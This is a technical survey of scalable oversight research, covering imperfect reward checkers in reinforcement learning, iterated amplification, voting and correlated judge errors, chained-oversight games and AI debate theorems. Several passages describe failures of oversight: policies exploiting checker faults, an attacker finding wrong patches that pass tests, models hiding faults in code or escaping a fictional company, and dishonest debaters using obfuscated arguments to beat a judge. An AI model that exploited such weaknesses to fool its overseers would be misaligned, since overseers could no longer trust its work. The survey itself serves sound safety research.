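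Tests for programs tend to miss errors. On one benchmark, the original tests passed 15% of programs that a larger set of tests rejected, though inspection showed that only about half of those were wrong. For 28.5% of sampled tasks on a software-engineering benchmark, an attacker that kept revising its attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

The rates can also change with the model being checked. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from stronger ones. If it accepted 85% of correct answers from both, J would fall from 0.53 to 0.02.

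In most of the training experiments, the researchers chose the error rates. Rad and colleagues, Plesner and colleagues' comparison of the two rates, and *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* injected random noise. Egashira, Moya, Arunkumar and their colleagues introduced systematic faults. El Mansouri and colleagues injected noise but also estimated both error rates, and from them J, for the three reward models in the table.

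The estimates came from a fifth of the training problems, with half of the correct answers altered to create wrong ones. The false positive rates therefore measure how often the checker accepted artificial mistakes, which may be easier or harder to spot than the policy's own.

### Correcting for known error rates

If both rates are known, a formula can remove the average effect of random error. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each score r, which is 0 or 1, with:

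(r − FPR)/J

With the average rates from the rare-kind example, the corrected reward is 1.14 for an accepted answer and −0.30 for a rejected one. A correct answer averages 1, as it would with a perfect checker, but the rare wrong answer averages 1.12 and so still has the highest expected reward. Any correction that applies the same increasing formula to every verdict has this limitation, because expected reward still rises with acceptance rate.

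Subtracting the group average cancels the shift by FPR, leaving only the division by J. If every prompt has the same error rates, that division acts like a higher learning rate and a weaker KL penalty. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the scaling by J, so El Mansouri and colleagues divide by an estimate of the true score's spread instead.

The correction raised one small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 52.5% to 59.2%. With the much noisier programming judge, two models gained 1.5 and 0.1 points.

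In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), Cai, Wang and colleagues propose a second correction that needs only the false negative rate, which they estimate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that the rules rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that the gains with real checkers were 1.2 to 2.8 points. They add that this method failed when wrong reference answers matched the model's mistakes, even with the true error rates supplied. They also report that nobody has tested either correction on errors a policy can exploit.

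*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids estimating error rates by learning only from rejections. The method is meant for checkers whose rejections are reliable. Rejections are unreliable in the rare-kind example, where the checker rejects 10% of correct answers but only 2% of the rare wrong ones, so the method would penalize correct answers more often than the rare wrong ones.

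Moya and colleagues prove that training records alone cannot solve the problem of a checker that accepts some wrong answers. The checker's verdicts, the policy's outputs and the gradients are exactly what they would be if all those answers were correct, so no monitor limited to these records can detect the errors. No correction based on the records can guarantee fewer accepted errors without the risk of losing correct answers.

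Some outside knowledge of correctness is therefore necessary. Egashira and colleagues used a correct checker for some training steps. Using it once every ten steps was enough to fix most plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step.

Moya and colleagues instead audit some of the accepted answers and adjust each update to make the errors they find less likely. In their digit task, this raised final accuracy from 2.2% to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Their theorem requires the audits to cover every accepted error that the policy produces. Auditing a quarter was probably enough here because the errors all came from copying the same kind of hint, whereas a real checker may have many unrelated faults.

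## Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training models on tasks that can't be audited because nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the model learns to imitate the combined result. The argument for it is an informal induction in which each round makes the model more capable and keeps it aligned. The closest theorem requires a very low failure rate at every step, and measurements of voting and of chained oversight suggest this would be hard to reach.

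### How a round works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, write H for the human expert and X for the model. Amplification means that H answers a question with help from copies of X. Distillation means training X to give the same answer directly. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H receives a question and asks a subquestion that would help. X answers it. After a fixed number of subquestions, H gives a final answer, and the system records all of H's decisions.
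2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
4. X learns to reproduce those answers without any help.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the framework, writes the recursion as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])). At first the model being trained, X, answers at random, so the human, H, can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those simple answers, H uses X's answers to tackle slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, X eventually approximates the work of an exponentially large team of copies of H.

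One intended use is comparing two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask about cost, usefulness and risks, and copies of X might split those questions further. H then decides how much each consideration matters. No outside score defines a good answer, because the goal is implicit in how H splits questions and combines the results. H therefore has much the same role as the preference oracle in self-play, and any mistake H makes consistently becomes part of what X learns.

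### What the experiments showed

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. In another task, X is given a permutation, a rule that sends each of 64 items to another, and must find where an item ends up after the rule is applied many times. To find where an item ends up after 12 applications, H asks X where it ends up after six, then asks where that result ends up after six more.

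X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. Splitting a question is much simpler than answering it, so amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 queries to H, while ordinary supervised training needed tens of millions of correct examples.

However, H was a hand-written program. It split every question suitably, and when it asked for a basic fact, such as where one application of the permutation takes an item, it automatically received the correct answer. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei expected later versions to include feedback from humans. The results are good evidence that training can be stable when its target keeps moving, but they provide none about alignment, since a model has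 no opportunity to pursue the wrong goal in a permutation problem.

In the experiments, X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. That system was in turn slightly less accurate on harder questions than X was on the questions one level below, because it needed several of X's answers to be right. If imitation lost 1% of right answers at each level, and each question depended on two answers from the level below, accuracy at the fifth level (32 to 63 applications of the permutation) would be 0.99³¹, or 73%. Keeping it at 95% would require a loss of at most 0.17% per level.

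### The inductive argument

*Capability Amplification* (Christiano, 2016) set out the reasoning two years earlier. The sequence starts with a policy that does nothing. Its amplification is what a person can do alone in a day. The next amplification is what a person can do in a day with help from copies of that amplified policy, and so on. By induction, every policy in the sequence is a computation built only from the behavior of a person with some tools. Christiano adds that "under some simple ergodicity assumptions" the sequence converges to a fixed point, which he calls Ω.

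This is the closest the scheme comes to a convergence guarantee, but the post doesn't prove convergence or give a rate. It also describes ideal amplification, without errors from distillation. Even if the sequence converges, Ω is defined by the person and the procedure, so showing that Ω is capable and safe requires separate arguments.

For ability, the key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues point out that the improvement can be small and inefficient, and that human organizations often outperform individuals. But small improvements may stop early. In an example from the 2016 post, people who have never learned calculus must write a textbook on general relativity, each working for only one day. Nobody has time to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people who can still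 write correct sentences about it. Christiano calls this kind of barrier an obstruction.

The alignment argument is that a well-meaning person helped by well-meaning assistants produces a well-meaning system. Critics reply that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. If no copy understands the textbook, perhaps none understands a large plan well enough to notice that it is harmful. The induction needs another premise to rule this out, and the algorithmic experiments could not test such a premise.

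Distillation errors could also build up from round to round. *Recursive Meta-Distillation* (Flouro and Chadwick, 2026) analyzes repeated distillation in which a fixed teacher supplies a share α of every training target. If each round adds an error of at most ε, measured by KL divergence, the model ends up within ε/α of that teacher. For ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, this bound is 0.1. The result holds whether or not the teacher is accurate. Iterated amplification has no such fixed teacher, because the answers X imitates come partly from X itself.

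### How errors compound

Three rounds of splitting each question into ten parts produce a thousand basic questions to answer. If each answer is right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. This underestimates the chance of a correct final answer when some parts are optional or H can notice that two answers conflict, but it is about right for a long proof or calculation in which every part matters.

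Christiano proposes reliability amplification as a remedy, in which several copies answer and then vote. If three copies answer independently, each with a 0.1% error rate, the majority is wrong about three times in a million, because at least two copies must be wrong. The chance that all thousand majorities are right is then about 99.7%.

Majority voting can keep the error rate from growing over many rounds, but only if it starts low enough. The table shows the error rate by round when each round combines ten sub-answers, all of which must be right, and each sub-answer is decided by a majority vote of three independent copies.

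| Round | Starting at 3% | Starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 7% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 13% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 39% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 98% |

Below about 3.5%, voting removes more errors than combining the answers adds, but above that threshold the system soon fails almost every time.

Shared mistakes undo much of the benefit of voting. In the example with a thousand answers, if all three copies share one in ten of their errors, the chance of getting every answer right drops from 99.7% to 90%. If they share half of their errors, it is 61%, and if they share all of them, it returns to 37%. Voting also makes errors more likely on questions that a copy usually gets wrong, since a 60% error rate becomes 65% after a vote of three. Finally, voting requires copies to recognize each other's good answers. If there are 99 different good answers and one bad one, and the copies cannot tell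 them apart, a vote leaves the error rate at 1%.

### How often judges share mistakes

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models, with up to 14 billion parameters, as judges of whether answers were correct. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and another model's solution, and gave 64,824 verdicts in each setting. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. The best of the ten possible three-member juries drawn from the top five judges scored 89.61%, a gain of 0.06 points, which is smaller than the margin of error. If its members had erred independently, it would have scored about 97%.

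Laddha and colleagues conclude that the top judges share most of their mistakes, but some of these may be errors in the verdicts used to score the judges. On one test, which involved choosing how a passage continues, six of the strongest judges, from two model families, all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% when they reasoned before answering. Comparing an answer with a reference answer is easy on this test, so such similar scores suggest that the program that set the correct verdicts may have been wrong on some items. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that the program can misread some answers, though they expect this to affect only a small fraction of problems.

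Other studies measured the dependence between judges more directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes (2026)* compared nine models from seven families with human annotations on questions about whether one sentence follows from, or best explains, others. The panel carried as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and going beyond five judges added almost nothing. *SynthAVE (2026)*, a study of product labelling for online shops, used this formula:

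effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The panel had n = 21 judge configurations, and the average correlation between their errors was ρ = 0.36, so it was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. It still outperformed every individual judge, so voting among models with different weaknesses can help.

Iterated amplification uses copies of one model, so it has less variety. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At a correlation of 0.53, three judges are equivalent to about one and a half independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than two.

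### A guarantee for long chains

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, prove a conditional guarantee for reasoning in up to L steps. It covers a fixed model working on one problem, so it concerns amplification without distillation. At each step, the model proposes k candidates. Critics reject some of them, a comparator votes r times on each remaining pair, and the candidate that wins the most pairs becomes the next step. The chance that the whole chain fails is at most:

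L × (P + k² · exp(−βm − 2rσ²))

P is the chance that none of the k candidates is good, and m is the number of times a critic examines each one. The critic rejects a bad candidate with probability at least β, and the comparator picks a good candidate over a bad one with probability at least ½ + σ.

The overall failure rate is at most δ if each of the L steps fails at most δ/L of the time. For 1,000 steps and 5% overall failure, this per-step limit is 0.00005, or one failure in 20,000 steps. The proof adds up the failure rates, so errors at different steps don't need to be independent.

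However, the theorem relies on strong assumptions about the judges. The critic must never reject a good step, and both β and σ must hold at every point the reasoning could reach, however unusual, which is a uniform condition like those in earlier sections. Repeated verdicts on the same candidates must also be independent, so the theorem does not cover a critic or comparator that makes the same mistake every time.

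Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that judging a single step can be computationally intractable even when checking the final result is easy. In timetabling, for instance, anyone can check a finished timetable for clashes, but finding out whether the first booking still allows a workable timetable may be as hard as completing the timetable.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues did measure their judges' accuracy, but only as an average over finished answers. Their critics rejected 3% to 6% of correct answers. An extension of the theorem allows for such mistakes by adding m times the false rejection rate to each step's failure bound. If the same rates applied to individual steps, one round of criticism would add at least 0.03, which is 600 times the limit for a 1,000-step chain. The theorem would then give no guarantee for a chain that used the critic, though the chain might still succeed because the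 bound can overstate the chance of failure. A developer could also omit the critic.

One critic did slightly worse than chance at judging software repairs. It accepted 94% of correct patches and 96% of wrong ones, so its Youden's index was −0.02.

Without the critic, the procedure relies on the comparator, which may need many votes. Suppose half of all candidates are good and the model proposes 16 at each step. With σ = 0.40, the value measured on competition mathematics, about 50 votes per pair are enough for 1,000 steps. With σ = 0.09, the value measured on software repairs when the comparator could read the surrounding code, the same number of steps takes nearly 1,000 votes per pair. These calculations assume that the measured averages hold everywhere.

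The software experiments also cast doubt on the independence of votes. The researchers drew eight patches for each of 500 problems, and at least one was correct for 79.0% of them. Choosing by comparison alone solved 75.5% of the problems with one vote per pair, 76.2% with three and 75.9% with fifteen. If the votes were independent and σ was positive on every pair, adding votes should have brought the share solved closer to 79.0%. The comparator therefore seems to have had persistent errors or ties on the problems where a correct patch was available but not chosen.

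Selection can still help with a single decision. A full system with critics and comparisons solved 76.4% of the software problems, versus 67.0% for one attempt. But on a task that required sentences to contain certain words, a similar system lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%, because the comparator's preferences did not match the requirement. The experiments mostly covered choices between complete answers, so long chains of such choices remain largely untested.

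### Chained oversight in four games

Amplification is one of several proposals in which a trusted model helps people supervise a stronger one, which then helps supervise the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or see through an opponent. They rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, using public comparisons of chatbots. Two players with equal Elo scores in a game would each win half the time, and a player with a 400-point advantage in that game would win ten times out of eleven.

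The researchers fitted lines relating general ability to skill at each role, then calculated the best chain of overseers for a model 400 points above the first overseer.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
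| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right half the time, so the figure for debate is less impressive than it looks. Success generally fell further as the target model became stronger, and for debate it approached 50%.

A chain of overseers divides the ability gap into smaller ones, but every step must succeed, so the calculation multiplies the steps' success rates. Suppose general ability helps both roles equally, and the overseer wins half its games against an equally able opponent. One step across 400 points succeeds 9.1% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or 5.8% together, so splitting the gap lowers the chance of success. If the game instead gives overseers a 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps together succeed 58% of the time. More steps therefore help only when the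 game favors the overseer enough.

That advantage can grow or shrink with ability. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped overseers more than their opponents, which is encouraging for supervising stronger models. In Backdoor Code, it helped the opponents more, mainly because stronger models more often produced a working hidden fault.

Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results of whole chains from those. Multiplying the rates assumes that the steps are independent, but a flaw that the first overseer misses might also make the second overseer less reliable. The calculation also treats each model as trustworthy once its overseer has won, which is the inductive step that amplification also needs. An overseer's win against a model told to deceive is weak evidence that the model will oversee honestly in the next round.

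## The debate theorems

In AI debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner, so each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Several theorems show that the honest side wins if both sides play well enough, even on questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone. The theorems in this section either assume that the judge decides each small claim correctly or define the correct answer by the judge's verdicts. The next section covers theorems that allow for judge errors.

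### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game for two agents, Alice and Bob:

1. Both agents see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the debate and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
4. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

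In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees most of the arguments about either place. But if both agents always choose their best reply, the line of argument they follow is evidence about all the others.

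The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer varies by setting. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) formalizes the claim by defining a debate as truth-promoting if optimal play by both debaters leads to the correct answer.

### What a limited judge can decide

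The first theorem, proved by Irving and colleagues, is that for any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in debate gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go is an example if the number of turns is limited. A polynomial-time judge is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

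The proof builds up from simpler cases. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If Alice supplies evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check. If Bob may reply, Alice wins only if she has a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob says. Each further exchange adds another condition of the form "there is a statement such that, for every reply". By a standard result in complexity theory, every PSPACE question can take this form with a polynomial number of exchanges.

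In a debate about how many primes there are up to 1,000, the judge only has to check whether one number is prime. The correct count is 168, but suppose Alice claims 169. She must also state the count up to 500. If she correctly says 95, she is claiming that there are 74 primes in the upper half. There are only 73, so Bob challenges that half. Alice then splits it in two, and the process repeats. After about ten rounds, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, and the judge tests it. For primes up to 10¹⁰⁰, the same debate takes about 333 rounds.

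The judge in this theorem is a program suited to the question, so it is correct by construction. A small error would break the result. For example, if the judge misclassifies 91 (7 × 13) as prime but is right about the other 999 numbers, Alice can claim 169 primes and place the extra one at 91, and Bob cannot win. If she honestly claims 168, Bob can steer the debate to 91 and beat her.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. A judge that often errs on its own can therefore benefit from debate. However, the debaters could not lie about a pixel's value, whereas a debater using ordinary language can misstate the evidence.

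### Obfuscated arguments

The PSPACE theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Without that assumption, a dishonest debater can make an argument with a flaw that nobody can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this obfuscated arguments problem with prime numbers.

Suppose x is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. A fast test shows that x isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Alice claims that x is prime. She splits the candidates for its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor x, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If he guesses a range, Alice splits it into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.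 He would need about 300 correct guesses in a row to narrow the range down to the factor.

Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she needs no special ability to argue this way. The problem also occurs outside mathematics, since it arose unprompted in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020. It undermines the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because here lying takes almost no effort and refuting the lie is infeasible.

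### Doubly-efficient debate

One solution is to make Alice write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers questions that a person could settle by following a long but manageable set of instructions. In the simplest version, Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob points to one he believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest Bob can find any error by carrying out the instructions himself. The debate is called doubly efficient because the honest debater and the judge both need only limited computation, even if the dishonest debater's is unlimited.

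Some steps call for human judgment, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues model as an oracle. The oracle can also represent other outside information, such as search results. In their main theorem the oracle is random. Each question has a fixed probability of a yes, and each answer is drawn independently. For example, if 75% of raters would see a clear flaw in a study, each query about whether the study has a clear flaw returns yes with a probability of 75%.

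The debate then works as follows:

1. At each step, Alice states the probability of a yes.
2. Alice and Bob each choose a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The fractional part of the sum decides whether this step counts as a yes, so neither can control the outcome.
3. Bob may stop the debate and challenge Alice's probability.
4. If he does, the judge puts that one question to many raters. Alice wins if their share of yeses is close enough to her figure, and otherwise she loses.
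5. If Bob never objects, the result of the last step is the verdict.

Checking a single step can't catch Alice if she misstates every probability slightly. Suppose a conclusion requires 1,000 yes answers, each with a true probability of 99.88%. The chance of getting all of them is about 30%. If Alice reports 99.98% for each, the chance appears to be 82%, even though each figure is off by only a tenth of a percentage point.

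The theorem therefore requires the instructions to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the oracle's probabilities change by at most ε, the probability of a final yes changes by at most K · ε. For the chain of 1,000 yeses, K would have to be at least 580. K can be much smaller when the evidence is redundant. If 90% of raters say yes to each of very many questions and the majority answer across questions decides the conclusion, the share of raters saying yes must fall to about 50% before the conclusion changes, so K is roughly 2.5.

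Under this condition, the judge needs on the order of K² human answers, however many steps the argument has. The protocol has a completeness of 3/5, which means that if the right answer is yes, an honest Alice gets a yes verdict at least 60% of the time against any Bob. Its soundness is 2/5, which means that if the right answer is no, any Alice gets a yes verdict at most 40% of the time against an honest Bob. Repeating the debate 131 times and taking the majority verdict is enough to make the result 99% reliable.

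### The cost of a constant number of queries

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe K = O(1), where K doesn't grow with the length of the argument, as the most interesting case. The amount of human judgment is then constant, but the constant in the published protocol is large. The protocol sets d = 150K and has the judge collect this many answers after a challenge:

r = 192 · d² · ln 100

For K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 19.9 million independent answers to the same question. If Bob objected in each of the 131 debates, the total would be 2.6 billion answers. For the chain of 1,000 yeses, a single challenge would take nearly 7 trillion.

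The debaters also need to predict human judgments extremely accurately. Alice loses a challenge if her prediction differs from the measured share of raters by 1/(4d) or more, which is 1/600 at K = 1. For example, if she predicts that 75% of raters will find a flaw in a study, she wins if the measured share is 75.1% and loses if it is 75.2%. In the proof, an honest Alice comes within 1/1,200 of the true share, which leaves an equal margin for chance variation among the raters. She does this by sampling her own model of the raters about 50 million times per step for a 1,000-step argument.

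The number of answers is high partly because the proof uses a loose inequality. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative, gives the same reliability with 3.3 million answers. But if opinion is evenly split, measuring it this precisely takes about 2 million answers whichever inequality is used, so a much smaller number would require a wider tolerance.

The published constants may not be the best ones to use, because Irving also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that version has different constants. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean constants, so the figure of 20 million applies only to the protocol as published. According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's page in an index of Lean software, the checked theorem covers the protocol's correctness and measures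 time only by oracle queries. It also assumes a slightly weaker form of the Lipschitz condition, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. Irving (2023) called the paper "just a baby step" in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*.

Computer checking rules out gaps in the reasoning, but it can't show that people behave like the oracle. The theorem allows raters to disagree, but it defines the right answer as whatever the instructions produce with that oracle, so the raters' balance of opinion cannot be wrong. If 75% of raters see a flaw in a sound study, an honest Alice must report 75%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that real judgments are probably flawed, and they leave open whether debate can work when the oracle answers some questions incorrectly or when the debaters have only an approximate model of human judgment.

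### Prover–estimator debate

Writing out every step can be very expensive. A programming agent, for instance, would have to document every part of its code in enough detail to answer any possible objection. Prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead allows Alice to split a claim into smaller ones and pursue only one of them. The two debaters have different jobs. Alice, the prover, makes and splits claims, while Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them:

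1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims and states whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random according to Bob's probabilities, and works out what it implies for the original claim. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction she named, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
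5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats with larger rewards. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

This removes the advantage of an obfuscated argument. In the example with ten ranges, Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still say that exactly one is false. Alice must find a mistake in Bob's figures. Since she doesn't know which range contains the factor, she will probably choose a true claim, where Bob's figure is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits the range again in the same way, the error falls to about one point, and her reward is small.

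Bob can now make things difficult for an honest Alice by casting slight doubt on many subclaims at once. The theorem therefore requires her argument to be ρ-stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ · ε, even if the errors tend to occur together.

Suppose a claim about a drug holds if most studies support it, and two thirds do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each supporting study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. If a claim instead requires 99 subclaims to all be true, one error is enough to overturn it. If that error is placed at random, each subclaim has a 1-in-99 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 99.

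The main theorem has two parts:

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, where d is the number of levels of splitting.
- Soundness: for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to her share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

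Instability can therefore make an honest Alice lose the debate, but it doesn't help a dishonest one. This asymmetry seems right for safety, though it excludes many arguments in which every step matters, such as long proofs.

Bob needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that includes q · 2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of subclaims. The q · 2^(3q) term is about 1,500 for three subclaims and 1.2 billion for nine. A vote over 99 studies could meet the stability condition, but q would be so large that the bound would be useless. Brown-Cohen and colleagues usually treat q as a constant.

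A second theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response. Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly if the conditions hold on nearly all questions. For ρ = 4 and five levels, each condition may fail on no more than one question in about 410,000.

Chen, Li and Xun, the paper's last three authors, found an error in the main theorem and corrected it in the July 2026 revision. The earlier definition of stability limited changes in conditional probabilities, the chances of one subclaim given the answers to others. The new definition limits changes in marginal probabilities, the chance of each subclaim taken separately.

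The two kinds of probability differ when errors are correlated. Take nine true subclaims, each with a 10% chance of a wrong answer, and a conclusion that follows the majority. If the errors are independent, the conclusion is wrong 0.09% of the time. If all nine answers are always wrong together, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the worst pattern of errors with the same marginal probabilities raises this to 18%. The revised definition allows for that pattern and gives ρ = 1.8. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* warns that a prover could supply pieces of evidence that share a blind spot and that a judge cannot distinguish from independent evidence.

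Here the oracle again stands for human judgment and gives a fixed yes-or-no answer to each basic question. Those answers define which conclusions are true. The definition of stability allows for wrong answers to subclaims, but the theorem has no term for human error in the last round.

### A simpler protocol and its limit

Prover–estimator debate guarantees correct results only on average over a set of questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on what Alice does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions for the same class of stable arguments. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses, or selects a subclaim for the next round. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both, meaning it is each player's best choice whatever the other does.

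Bob can select one of Alice's supporting claims at random, with suitable probabilities. Suppose Alice falsely claims that most studies support a conclusion, and lists two thirds of them as supporting it. At least a quarter of the listed studies are then false examples, so a random choice finds one at least 25% of the time. If she had listed only 50 out of 99, a single false example could make her claim false, and Bob would object that the argument is too sensitive.

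Bob's chance of following a lie through one round is at least 1/ρ, so his chance over d rounds is at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and five rounds, this lower bound is 1 in 1,024. At that rate, he has a 99% chance of catching Alice at least once in about 4,700 debates. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims over five levels, checking every branch would mean examining 9.5 billion basic claims.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. Such a protocol needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find a false subclaim with constant probability. A protocol that uses fewer queries would have to exploit some further structure in people's judgments.

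As before, the black box defines the truth. The large number of debates would make even rare mistakes a problem in practice. If Alice loses as soon as one basic claim is decided against her, and people wrongly reject 0.1% of true claims, an honest Alice would have about a 99% chance of losing over 4,700 debates.

### How much of the debate the judge must read

Debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to reach the right verdict, including bits of the question. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that if all n bits of a question matter, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. They also prove that a judge can decide a question by reading on the order of log n bits exactly when it belongs to PSPACE/poly, the class of problems solvable in polynomial space with a hint of polynomial length that depends only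 on the length of the question.

Again, one debater does the computation and the other points to an error in it. If a circuit of about a million logic gates can answer the question, Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and 3 more to check that gate's output against its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits.

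This measure counts what the judge reads, not the length of the debate, since Alice still writes about a million bits. For harder PSPACE questions, the debaters also need unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't address obfuscated arguments. The judge is a fixed procedure that always reads and checks correctly, and the model contains no oracle for human opinion. A person with a 1% chance of misreading each bit would read all 23 correctly 79% of the time.

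### Debate as a repeated game

All these results concern what happens when debaters play well. Researchers have separately studied how debaters could learn to do so. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as a game that the same two players repeat T times, each choosing from N possible statements. A player's regret is how much better they would have done by making the single best statement, chosen in hindsight, in every round. If one player's gain is the other's loss and both keep their average regret low, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

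The number of possible statements, N, is enormous in ordinary language, so a method that tries every statement would never finish. Chen and colleagues use an algorithm whose total regret over T debates grows like √(T · ln N). If there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible statements and we ignore constants, the average regret falls to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, after about 277,000 debates.

The oracle in this work is a routine, not a judge. It finds the best reply to the opponent's past play after adding random noise to the payoffs. Without the noise, no efficient algorithm can avoid regret that grows with √N. Obfuscated arguments are effective because good replies are hard to find, but the analysis assumes this difficulty away by counting each oracle call as a single step.

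Like the self-play theorems, this one takes the judge's payoffs as given, so it holds whether or not the judge rewards true answers. Chen and colleagues cite the view that optimal play can produce truthful agents, but their theorem doesn't test it. They also tried adding noise to debates between GPT-3.5 models on 100 reading questions. The judge chose the correct answer more often with the best of three variants (p = 0.045), but this is weak evidence given the multiple comparisons.

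In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) assume that each player has N possible statements, of which a small set of r earn more than all the others whatever the opponent does. The players don't know at the start which statements are in this set. The algorithm finds good statements without searching through all N. Play then converges to a correlated equilibrium, in which a player who is assigned a move cannot gain by switching to another.

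The theorem bounds swap regret, the gain a player could have made by consistently replacing some statements with others. For T debates and r good statements, the bound is of order √(T · r³ · ln r). Ignoring constants, the bound on average regret per debate falls to 0.1 after about 230,000 debates with ten good statements, and after about 460 million with 100.

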